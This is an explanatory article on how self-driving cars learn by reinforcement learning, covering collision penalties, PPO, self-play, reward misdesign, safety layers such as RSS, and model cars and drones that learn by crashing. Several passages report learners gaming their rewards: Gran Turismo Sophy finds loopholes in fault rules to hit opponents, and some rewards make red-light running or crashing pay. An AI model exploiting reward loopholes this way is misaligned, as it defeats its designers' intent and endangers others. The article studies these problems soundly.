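# How self-driving cars learn driving rules by trial and error, and what aggression and collisions teach them

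## What does it mean for a car to learn by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it act, scoring the result with a number, and adjusting the program to earn higher scores later. It first became known for playing board games and video games and has since spread to robotics. In a self-driving car, the program takes in the state of the road several times a second and chooses how to steer, accelerate and brake. When turning across oncoming traffic, it sometimes goes early and sometimes waits, and over many attempts training favours whichever scored better, without an engineer writing a rule that the car should wait.

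Some of those attempts end in a crash, but almost never one involving a real car. Nearly all learning from collisions happens in simulation, where a crash damages nothing, and a small part uses model vehicles. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, that developers rarely start a learner on a physical machine because it does expensive damage while it is still exploring.

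Researchers occasionally use full-sized test vehicles. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018) describes a car that did all its exploring and learning on board, with a safety driver ready to take over. It was scored on how far it drove before the driver intervened. In the road trial in *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), the car drove almost at random for the first 10,000 steps, and a human took over frequently. By 80,000 steps, it completed its route alone. Neither method requires a collision, because a person can step in first.

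No published evidence shows robotaxis experimenting with crashes on public roads. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's own account, describes reinforcement learning as an "inner loop" that runs in a simulator. In a separate outer loop, software flags poor driving in logs from real roads, and the company tests a correction in simulation before releasing it. Tesla gives far less detail. The release notes in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) list an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage in the training of its driver-assistance network.

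### Rules, imitation and reward

The oldest way to make a program drive is to write the rules by hand. Simulators still use the Intelligent Driver Model to control traffic, a formula that sets a car's acceleration to keep a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. Anyone can inspect such a rule, but whoever writes the rules has to foresee every situation, which Zhang and colleagues consider close to impossible where many road users react to one another.

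Imitation avoids the need to write rules by hand. Engineers record human drivers and train a network to output whatever the human did. The network also has the advantage of picking up human habits without anyone having to specify them. But the recordings mostly show competent driving, so the network has few examples of how to recover from its own small errors, and one error can lead to a larger one. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) illustrates this with two versions of one driving network, each starting close to the edge of the road with a slow turn to make. The imitation-trained version steers too little and drifts off the road. The version with reinforcement learning slows down and works its way back to the lane. This is only one example, but the explanation applies generally. A network that makes mistakes in training often ends up near the road edge, so it gets practice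 at recovering that recordings of human drivers seldom provide.

In reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a score, and the software learns through training which actions earn a high one. This takes an enormous amount of practice, and the score has to capture what the engineer wants. Companies can also add safeguards to the learned software. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate safety layer that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law.

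### One turn of the loop

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a traffic simulator called Gigaflow for this kind of training. Every 0.3 seconds of simulated time, each car receives a list of numbers that includes its speed and steering angle, its distance from the centre of the lane, the shape of the nearby road edge, and the position, size and velocity of up to 20 other road users within 200 metres. The list doesn't include other drivers' destinations, which a driver on a real street wouldn't know either.

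The policy is the learned function that turns what the car observes into steering and acceleration. In Gigaflow, it assigns a probability to each of 12 actions, which combine four changes in forward acceleration (a sharp decrease, a mild decrease, no change or a mild increase) with three changes in sideways acceleration. The simulator uses these probabilities to pick an action for each car at random, moves all the cars, and checks whether any two outlines touch. It penalizes collisions but doesn't model the damage.

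The penalty is part of the reward, the number the learner receives after each action and tries to maximise over time. Penalties are negative rewards. Gigaflow sums nine terms, including points for reaching waypoints and penalties for contact, leaving the road, uncomfortable acceleration and crossing a stop line on red. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses only three values: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

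One run from start to finish is an episode. In the work of Cornelisse and colleagues an episode is a nine-second traffic scene, or about 90 decisions at ten a second. What the learner tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a discount slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, for example, a +1 for arriving at the 50th step is worth 0.61 at the start, and the same +1 at the 80th step is worth only 0.45, so a quicker trip gives a higher return. The discount also means that if a red light lasts long enough, running it can raise the return despite the penalty. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues capped red lights at ten seconds in training for this reason.

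Exploration means trying actions whose outcome the learner does not yet know. Because the policy assigns a probability to each action, a car that nearly always waits at a junction will occasionally pull out. Sometimes it crashes, and sometimes it discovers that the gap was big enough, which it could not have learned by always waiting.

All of this requires a simulator, a program that stands in for the road, rather than a recording. Waymo compares replayed traffic to stepping into a video, where the surrounding cars keep moving but don't react to the new car. In a closed-loop simulator, the car behind brakes when the learner brakes. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* makes the same case for the company's own training software, because small errors add up and become visible when every braking or steering choice changes what happens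 next.

The simulated road may not resemble the real one. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University warns that even the best simulator cannot include every random hazard, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University says that developers do too little testing to know whether their simulators are good enough. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did all their work in simulation, and they say that nobody can use it to make claims about physical cars until the policies have been transferred to them.

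### How the policy changes

The last step of the loop is to adjust the policy. Most of the driving research covered here does this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it calculates which way to nudge the network's internal numbers so that actions that turned out well become more probable.

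"Well" here means better than expected. Suppose a car is waiting at a junction and its policy gives pulling out a probability of 30%. A second network, called the value network or critic, estimates the return a car can expect from that position. If the car pulls out and gets across, its return may be higher than the estimate. The actual return minus the estimate is the advantage of that action. A positive advantage raises the probability of pulling out in similar situations, while a negative one, such as after a crash, lowers it. PPO does this for a large batch of decisions at once, then gathers a new batch with the updated policy.

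What distinguishes PPO is a limit on how much any one batch can change. Write ρ for the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and A for its advantage. PPO then maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds and ε is a small number such as 0.2. For the car at the junction, a good outcome gives the training a reason to raise 30% as far as 36%, and no reason to go further on that batch. After a bad outcome the incentive stops at 24%. One lucky dash through traffic therefore cannot turn a cautious driver into a reckless one overnight. The limit matters in practice. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result. With ε at 0.2 the average was 0.82. With no limit it was −0.39, because on one task the training left the robot far worse than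 it had started.

Training can also include a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, so that the car doesn't stop exploring too early. Another refinement is to discard uneventful moments, which make up most driving. When a car goes straight down an empty lane, it earns about what the critic predicted, so the advantage is close to zero and there is little to learn. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discard up to 80% of their samples for this reason and train on the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than the critic predicted.

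### Practising against copies

A car learning to drive needs other traffic. In self-play, copies of the policy being trained control the other road users. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a single network drives every vehicle. The network takes in each vehicle's observations and returns an action for that vehicle, and PPO updates the network once the vehicles have together gathered enough experience. This saves computing time. It also means, as Cornelisse and colleagues point out, that the other drivers improve at the same rate as the learner. Gigaflow's cars wander out of their lanes and crash early in training, but much later they are able to merge. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) train this way in simulation, using a detailed map of a real city where they hope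 eventually to deploy the result.

Self-play became well known through games like chess and Go, which are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In purely cooperative tasks, everyone shares one score. Driving falls between these extremes and is called a mixed-motive game. Drivers compete for the same piece of road because each wants to reach their own destination, preferably without waiting, but they all want to avoid collisions.

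### Two cars and one gap

Two cars arrive from opposite ends of a street where parked vans leave room for only one car at a time. Each can go or yield. In this example, with invented numbers, a car gets 2 points for passing first, 1 for passing second, and 0 if both wait, while each car loses 10 in a collision. Each cell gives car A's points first, then car B's.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
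| **A goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **A yields** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither car can do better by changing its choice while the other keeps its own. Both going is unstable because either car could get 1 instead of −10 by yielding. Both yielding is also unstable because either car could get 2 by going. A going and B yielding is stable because A would do worse by yielding and B would do worse by going. B going and A yielding is stable for the same reason.

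So there are two stable outcomes, and the payoffs give no basis for choosing between them. The two cars' payoffs total 3 points in either outcome, and each car gets more points in the one where it goes first.

Suppose the cars have nothing else to go on and must both follow the same strategy. The best they can settle into is choosing at random whether to go. If the other car goes with probability p, going earns 2(1 − p) − 10p points on average and yielding earns p. These are equal at p = 2/13, so each car goes about 15% of the time. This is also an equilibrium, but a poor one, because the cars collide in roughly one meeting out of 42, both yield in 72% of meetings, and average 0.15 points each. A larger collision penalty would make both cars more hesitant but still wouldn't determine which one goes.

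A driving protocol, meaning any shared rule for which road user does what, settles it. An example is "the car with the vans on its side waits". If each car is on the favoured side half the time, the average rises to 1.5 points and the collisions stop. Real drivers can also decide more than once, as they roll forward, slow down and watch what the other car does. But the rule must depend on something both can observe. This requirement is strict in self-play, because one network drives both cars. If the two received identical observations, they would have identical probabilities of going, and only chance could separate them. A difference in distance, speed or side of the road lets the same policy send one car through and hold the other back.

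The reverse rule, under which the car with the vans on its side goes first, would work just as well if everyone followed it, so either rule is a convention. Zhang and colleagues note that games of this kind usually have more than one equilibrium, and a reward only for arriving safely doesn't steer training towards the one that people use. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a policy trained with only that reward may learn to drive in reverse, or on the wrong side of the road. Such a policy can do perfectly well among copies of itself. But if a car that learned one rule for the gap meets a driver who follows the other, both may go, because each is following a rule that has always worked before.

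## What does a collision teach a learning algorithm?

When both cars drive into the gap between the vans, the simulator detects that their outlines overlap and subtracts a penalty from each car's reward. By then it is too late to avoid the crash. The choice that led to it came two or three seconds earlier, when the reward was zero, so training has to attribute the penalty to that earlier choice.

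### From the contact back to the decision

A collision penalty automatically counts against earlier actions, because the return of an action includes every later reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a penalty of 1 that arrives three seconds after the car pulled out lowers the return of pulling out by 0.74. It also lowers the return of everything the car did in between, including the hard braking in the last half second, which was correct. The algorithm can't tell from one crash that pulling out was the mistake and braking was not, but it can from thousands of attempts, because cars that brake late hit something less often than cars that don't brake at all, and cars that wait rarely hit anything.

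The critic shortens the process. Write V(s) for its estimate of the return from situation s, and V(s′) for its estimate one step later. A common way to calculate the advantage of an action is

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the critic assigns a value of 1.5 to waiting at the mouth of the gap and 0.6 to rolling into it while another car approaches (both numbers are invented). Rolling forward earns no reward on that step, so its advantage is 0 + 0.99 × 0.6 − 1.5, or about −0.91. Training makes the move less probable even though no collision has occurred, and even if the other driver brakes in time. The critic assigns the situation a low value only because earlier cars crashed after entering it.

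Cusumano-Towner and colleagues checked whether Gigaflow's critic had learned to recognize danger in this way. They placed a simulated test car at every position on a stretch of road and recorded the critic's value estimates. The estimates were low when the car took a sharp corner too fast. Near another vehicle moving at 36 km/h, they were low in front of that vehicle when the test car was stationary, and behind it when the test car was moving faster.

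Many simulators also end the episode when a car crashes, so the car loses any reward it could still have collected. This acts as a second penalty only if that reward would have been positive. Some reward functions subtract a small amount at every step to discourage dawdling, so a car stuck in a traffic jam keeps losing reward until the episode ends. Crashing would stop these losses, so the collision penalty has to be large enough to outweigh that benefit.

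### The price of pushing through

Sisask and colleagues publish their reward in enough detail to work out what a collision costs. In their simulated Tartu, the Estonian city whose map they use, a car has up to eight waypoints to reach and earns 0.25 for each. Hitting another vehicle costs

C(1 + 0.1v)

where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is a number between 0 and 1 that the simulator draws at random for each car, so that the streets fill with different kinds of driver. If C is 0.5 or more, the collision also ends the episode for that car. Running out of time has no such effect on the return, because the training fills in the missing future with the critic's estimate.

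Suppose a car creeping forward at 1 m/s can reach its next waypoint only by pushing into a gap. With C at 0.1, the penalty for contact is 0.11, and the reward for reaching the waypoint is 0.25. If we ignore the discount and the small rewards for keeping to the lane, pushing through increases the car's total reward even if contact is certain. The same is true at any speed below 15 m/s (54 km/h).

When C is 0.9, the penalty for contact is 0.99, and the car also loses the reward for its remaining waypoints. If all eight are still ahead, that reward is 2. A car that gives up the contested waypoint can still get 1.75. A car that pushes for it gets 2 if there is no contact and −0.99 if there is, so if the probability of contact is q, it gets 2 − 2.99q on average. This is more than 1.75 only if q is below about 8%.

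| C | Cost of contact at 1 m/s | Does contact end the episode? | Pushing pays if the contact risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | No | anything up to 100% |
| 0.49 | 0.54 | No | below 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | Yes | below 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | Yes | below 8% |

Most of the deterrent comes from ending the episode. Raising C from 0.49 to 0.5 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, but it cuts the acceptable risk from 46% to 10% because a collision then ends the episode. Raising C further to 0.9 hardly changes the acceptable risk. The deterrent also weakens as the car nears the end of its route. With C at 0.9 and only one waypoint left, the car has little reward left to lose, so pushing increases its expected reward as long as the risk is below 20%.

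These are upper limits because waiting usually only delays a waypoint, which makes the gain from pushing much smaller. Still, the calculation is consistent with the training results, in which cars with C below 0.1 were involved in about half of all collisions. The penalty also rises slowly with speed. A car moving at 10 m/s has a hundred times the kinetic energy it has at 1 m/s, but its collision penalty is less than twice as large.

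### How many crashes will a reward accept?

Whether a collision penalty is big enough depends on everything else in the reward, so it is hard to judge from the penalty alone. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found a way to calculate it. They examined the reward functions in ten published papers, writing to the researchers for details the papers left out. For nine of the functions, they could compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine functions give the crash a higher score.

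The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues calculated that on a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway gets 501 points and a car that stays parked gets 0. The deterrent to crashing is almost entirely the loss of points for the remaining 500 metres.

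Two reward functions rank the parked car higher. For these, Knox and colleagues worked out the crash rate at which driving becomes no better than staying parked. If p is the share of drives that succeed and G is the return, the break-even point is where

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of the two comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing junctions with a blocked view. Their car loses 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful left turn takes four seconds, or 20 steps, which gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway gives −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that sits still until the 20-second limit loses 1. Then

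p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

Under this reward, a car that makes about five successful turns for every crash scores as well as one that never moves. The turn is about 20 metres long, so such a car crashes every 0.11 km.

The other paper, from 2019, describes LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. Its penalty grows with the square of the speed, and its break-even point is one crash per 1.02 km. (The appendix gives the crash return as −515.71, apparently by mistake. The formula gives about −2,342, which leads to 1.02 km.) This is the strictest of the nine, but its break-even crash rate is still 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

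The sample is old, but newer work shows the same pattern. In Cornelisse and colleagues' 2026 reward function, the penalty for a crash is only as large as the reward for arriving. Without discounting, a car that crashes on 49% of its trips and completes the rest still scores higher than a parked one. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also concludes that reward design gets too little attention in driving research.

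The trained cars don't necessarily crash every kilometre, because the test compares only dangerous driving with not driving. On most roads a car can also drive carefully, which earns nearly as much reward as rushing and avoids the penalty, so even a small penalty is enough to make careful driving the best policy. The calculation matters where caution greatly reduces the reward, as in heavy traffic, where a car may wait a very long time for a safe gap.

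One practical reason to keep collision penalties low is that an untrained car crashes constantly. If each crash carries a very large penalty, the best strategy the car can find is to stay put, and it then learns nothing more about driving. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Many had also added rewards or penalties for particular habits. One reward function penalised every lane change, which discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably.

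Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low collision penalty and raising it as the policy improves, until it reaches a level that people would accept on real roads. To find that level, they propose expressing every part of the reward in money. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed ride is worth $10, the penalty for a crash that kills one person would offset the reward from more than a million rides.

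### When accidents are rare

Penalties in the millions create a different problem. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argue in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that this problem rules out learning safety from reward alone. They use overtaking as an example. An ordinary attempt has a return between −1, for staying stuck behind the other vehicle, and 1, for passing it smoothly. With probability p, the attempt ends in an accident and the return is −r.

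If an accident has probability p and penalty r, accidents lower the average return by pr. When p is one in a million and r is 100, that is 0.0001, so a reckless driver who completes slightly more overtakes still gets a higher average return. To ensure that recklessness never raises the average return, pr has to be about 2, the difference between the best and worst ordinary outcomes. With the same p, r has to be about 2 million.

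Now consider how much the return varies from one attempt to the next. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Ordinary attempts add almost nothing to it, but an accident adds about r², or 4 × 10¹², once in a million attempts:

variance ≈ pr² = 10⁻⁶ × (2 × 10⁶)² = 4 × 10⁶

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the variance is at least pr² − (pr + 1 − p)², which here is only about 9 less than that figure. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 2,000, in a task where ordinary outcomes differ by at most 2.

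Averaging over N attempts divides this spread by √N. After 4 million attempts, the estimate of the average return is still typically off by 1, which is half the ordinary range. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 400 million attempts. The policy also changes after every batch, so the estimate starts to go out of date as soon as training uses it.

In training with batches of 10,000 attempts, about 99 batches in 100 contain no accident. The penalty has no effect in those batches, so training pushes the policy towards bolder overtaking. In the remaining batch, one accident lowers the average return by 200 points and makes whatever that car was doing look catastrophic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that subtracting the critic's estimate from each return doesn't solve this, because the estimate depends on the same rare accidents and is just as hard to get right. Any method that learns only from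 the average return also needs examples of accidents, and it takes a million attempts on average to get one. In their own example, accidents are even rarer, with p at one in a billion.

### Safety rules outside the learner

They respond by taking safety out of the reward and dividing the driving between two components. A learned policy chooses what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and for each nearby vehicle whether to give way, go first or keep clear of it. A planner that involves no learning then selects the path for the next second that best fits the Desires, rejecting any path that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same moment.

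If the learned part chooses badly, the car may wait too long or annoy other drivers, but the planner should still keep it from hitting them. The policy therefore no longer needs a penalty in the millions, which removes the variance that the penalty caused. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried this on a double merge, where traffic from two roads must cross over within a short stretch. Because their software was proprietary and nobody else could reproduce the result, they call it a demonstration.

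The weak point is the word "predicted". A planner that avoids where the other car should be can still hit it where it actually goes. The same three researchers addressed this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS works from a worst case with limits on it. When one car follows another, it assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car keeps accelerating throughout its response time and only then brakes. The rear car has to stay at least this far behind:

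d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the response time, a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it will then apply, and B is the front car's hardest braking. If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the distance is about 40 metres.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car must brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to 22 metres. That difference matters in dense traffic, where other drivers will cut into a 40-metre gap. So someone still has to decide how much delay a reduction in risk is worth. Under RSS, people make that decision when they set the braking figures, which anyone can inspect. In a learned policy, the decision is implicit in the balance between the collision penalty and the other rewards,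 so it is harder to see. The "responsibility" in the name refers to blame, since a car that follows the rules should not cause a crash, but another car may still hit it.

Companies now describe similar arrangements in their products. Plus (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says its learned planner proposes several paths, and a separate layer called Guardrails screens them with collision checks before the truck follows one. This is the company's own description, and it gives no figures for how often Guardrails intervenes.

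### A limit on crashes instead of a price

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety inside the training but removes the need to guess the right penalty. The engineer sets a limit d on the crash rate, and training looks for the policy with the highest return among those that stay within it. The usual method attaches a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, to crashes. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

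λ ← max(0, λ + η(crash rate − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Say the limit is one crash per 1,000 episodes, λ is 10 and η is 1,000. If the current policy crashes five times per 1,000 episodes, λ rises by 1,000 × 0.004 to 14, and in the next round every crash costs 14 points. Once the crash rate drops below the limit, the price comes down again. This does automatically what Knox and colleagues recommend doing by hand, and it lets the engineer state an acceptable crash rate directly.

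Lagrangian methods, which adjust the crash penalty to keep the crash rate under a limit, don't help much when crashes are rare, because each adjustment needs a measured crash rate. If the limit is one crash per million episodes, a batch of 10,000 episodes will contain no crash 99% of the time when the policy is exactly at the limit, and 90% of the time when it crashes ten times too often. In both cases the penalty mostly drifts down, with an occasional jump. The limit also applies to the average over many trips, so it doesn't rule out any particular dangerous manoeuvre, as a planner with hard constraints does. Researchers have proposed combining the two approaches. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (2024) builds on work that includes both Lagrangian methods and "shielding", in which a separate component blocks unsafe actions while the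 policy is still learning.

### What billions of simulated kilometres change

Simulation is now fast enough to run a million episodes per accident, a number that seemed prohibitive in 2016. Gigaflow simulates 7.2 million km of driving an hour on a single eight-GPU machine, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained their largest policies on 1.6 billion km in under ten days. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, so the run would have contained about 1,900 crashes even if Gigaflow's cars had driven that well from the first hour. If each episode is one kilometre long and accidents happen once in a million episodes, the standard error over the whole run falls to about 0.05, which is small enough to compare policies.

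But Gigaflow updates its policy throughout the run. Each update uses 256,000 decisions. At the run's average of 1.6 metres per decision, that is about 400 km of driving, or perhaps 2,000 km including the uneventful moments that the filter discards. At the human crash rate, hundreds of updates in a row would pass without a crash, so the batch problem remains. Yet the policy learned to drive safely in simulation. In a test with less noise and every car set to put safety first, the simulated cars averaged over 3 million km between incidents.

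The 2016 argument fails to predict this for two reasons. First, crashes are not rare for most of the training. They are common early on, so the critic learns to recognise danger and can keep giving low values to dangerous situations after crashes become scarce. Second, the penalty doesn't need to be in the millions if careful driving gives up little reward. Sisask and colleagues modelled their reward on Gigaflow's, and their highest collision penalty at 20 m/s is 3 points, equal to the reward for twelve waypoints. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a penalty that makes recklessness unprofitable in every conceivable case, and their arithmetic still holds for that goal. At their figure of one accident in a billion episodes, the entire Gigaflow run would contain one or two accidents.

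More simulated kilometres also provide only the kinds of accident that the simulator can produce. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* reports that performance rises in proportion to the amount of self-play. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tracked policies through 100 billion steps of self-play and measured their at-fault collisions, meaning contact caused by the car under test, both among copies of themselves and among cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model. Extra training did not close the gap in collisions between the two kinds of traffic, whether the reward was simple or included comfort and lane-keeping. The paper credits Gigaflow with a promising remedy, varying the reward weights so that the copies drive differently from one another.

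The 3-million-km figure comes from traffic made up entirely of cautious copies of the same driving policy, so comparing it with the human crash rate is weak evidence of how safe the policy would be on real streets. Gigaflow also leaves out most of perception. If a real car crashes because it mistook a trailer for open sky, a simulator that gives every car the correct positions of the objects around it will never reproduce that crash. Hard constraints don't solve this either, since a planner can't steer around a vehicle that the sensors have missed.

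### Any contact, or only contact that is the car's fault

The Tartu formula has no term for blame, so a car waiting at a junction is penalized by C when another car runs into it. This is defensible because the waiting car might have been able to move out of the way, and a driver penalized for every collision learns to look out for other people's mistakes. The drawback is that such a driver will probably also give way to anyone who drives aggressively.

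The problem is acute in car racing, because a racer who always gives way loses. Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that Sony AI trained by reinforcement learning to race in a PlayStation driving game, beat four of the world's best players. *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) describes a reward meant to make Sophy competitive while respecting rules of sportsmanship that nobody has written down precisely. Human stewards judge these races and penalize dangerous driving. Such penalties were a major reason Sophy lost its first match in July 2021, although it was already faster than its opponents.

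Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* describes how the team adjusted the collision penalty. At first, the agent, Sophy, lost points for being in any collision. The team then looked for more selective rules that would penalise the car at fault. It considered training a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled collisions, so it wrote rules by hand, based on the examples it had and on conversations with stewards. Every version of the penalty left a loophole that let Sophy hit an opponent.

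According to *Fast and Daring Wins the Race*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, the final reward penalised every collision with an opponent and added a further penalty in situations where the car is typically at fault. Because every collision is penalised, the car can no longer use a loophole in the fault rules to make contact without penalty. The further penalty makes causing a crash worse for the car than being hit, so it has less reason to back away from every opponent that comes close.

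Blame also affects how safe a finished policy appears. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested Gigaflow's policy on 44,097 scenarios based on recorded traffic, it was in 187 collisions. They reviewed all of them and judged that their policy was at fault in five. In most of the others, the policy could not have avoided a simulated car that hit it, or the vehicles already overlapped when the scenario began. They published the videos, which matters because a policy's developers have an interest in who is blamed.

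## Does a car have to hit something to learn where the limit is?

Simulated cars can hit things thousands of times before they learn to stop in time. A physical machine can learn the same way if it is light, slow or cheap to repair, and around 2016 several groups built machines that did. With full-sized cars, researchers have looked for signs other than a collision that the car has gone too far.

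### Model cars that learned together

Toyota and Preferred Networks, a Tokyo machine-learning company, began joint research on self-driving cars in October 2014 (Preferred Networks, *Joint R&D with Toyota on Self-driving Cars*, 2014). The following June, Preferred Networks showed a video of robots controlled by distributed deep reinforcement learning, in which several machines gather experience at the same time and learn from all of it. Preferred Networks' *June 9-10 Interop Tokyo 2015* (2015) credits the technique to Eiichi Matsumoto.

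In December 2015, Toyota (2015) said it would invest 1 billion yen in the company and demonstrate its technology at CES, the electronics fair held in Las Vegas each January. In the demonstration, several model cars would learn not to collide with each other on a course with rubber poles. The cars earned points for not hitting the poles or one another, according to Electronics360's *Toyota's Autonomous Cars Learn How to Avoid Obstacles* (2016).

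The fullest account is Peter Rothenberg's *Preferred Networks' technology plans to drive your car* (2016), written for the news site Tech in Asia. It describes six white cars that shared sensor data over a network and crashed frequently at first. After two hours of learning they could drive a set course, and after 12 hours they could make complex movements and cope with a red car whose human driver deliberately got in their way. If all six cars ran the whole time, they gained 72 hours of driving experience in those 12 hours, and a crash by one car could change how all six drove.

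The companies' own material confirms the demonstration but not the training times. In his slides *How AI Revolutionizes Robotics and Automotive Industries*, Hido (2016), then chief research officer of Preferred Networks, describes silver cars that learned to avoid obstacles and other cars, including a manually controlled red one. He doesn't say how long the training took. Preferred Networks' project page, *Transportation*, lists the demonstration without any figures, and Toyota's announcement came out before the fair. The figures of two hours and 12 hours therefore come from Rothenberg's article, which appeared eight months later. It is also unclear how many crashes there were and how much of the practice took place on the physical models rather than in a simulator.

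### Slow collisions first

A model car survives a bump at walking pace, but a fast crash can break it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) tried to keep a robot's early collisions slow. The robot uses a neural network that takes in the current camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and predicts the probability of hitting something within about the next two seconds. At each step, the robot compares a fixed set of plans, carries out the first movement of the best-scoring one and plans again.

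The trouble is that a network trained on only a few crashes can be badly wrong about a scene unlike any in its training data. To detect this, Kahn and colleagues trained several copies of the network, each on a different random sample of the same data. They also ran the copies repeatedly with some of their units randomly switched off, a technique called dropout. In familiar scenes, the outputs lie close together. In unfamiliar scenes, they spread out. The estimated collision probability takes this spread into account:

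P = L(m + ks)

Here m is the average of the raw outputs, s is their standard deviation, k sets how much caution the spread adds, and L(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) converts a raw output into a probability. The cost of a plan is then

cost = task cost + P × wv²

where v is the robot's speed and w is the weight on collisions. The cost of a collision therefore rises in step with the energy of the impact, unlike the penalty in the simulated Tartu.

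In an example with invented weights, the robot should drive at 1.2 m/s, the task cost is its shortfall from that speed, w is 2 and k is 1. In a familiar corridor, the outputs average −2 with almost no spread, so P is about 0.12 and the total cost is lowest at the full 1.2 m/s. In a strange room, the average is again −2 but the spread is 3, which raises P to 0.73. The total cost is now lowest at 0.34 m/s, where a collision would have about a twelfth of the energy of one at 1.2 m/s.

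Kahn and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car with contact switches on its front, and let it crash at full speed. Each training run was about 15 minutes of driving, in bursts of up to five seconds. Both versions learned to finish almost 70% of their drives without a collision. The version that took the spread into account had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than the one that ignored it, but with only two training runs for each version, that difference could easily be chance.

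The results for a small drone are clearer. Over five training runs per version, the cautious drone had substantially fewer collisions, especially at high speed. It also took longer to approach its target speed of 1.6 m/s and had not reached it by the end of training.

Kahn and colleagues tested in simulation whether simply slowing the drone would have worked as well. They replaced the spread with a constant, which adds the same caution everywhere. Small constants made training no safer, and a large one made it safer but left the drone far too slow. Increasing w didn't make training safer either, probably because when the network wrongly predicts a collision probability near zero, even a heavy penalty adds little to the cost.

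The method depends on the spread between the outputs being large where there is danger and small where there is none. The robot will drive at full speed into a dangerous new scene if the outputs happen to agree there, and it will never speed up in a safe one if they keep disagreeing.

### Crashing 11,500 times on purpose

Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, deliberately crashed a hobby drone 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments. The drone flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point and tried another direction. This took about 40 hours of flying, or one crash every 12 or 13 seconds. The drone had a protective hull that was cheap and easy to replace.

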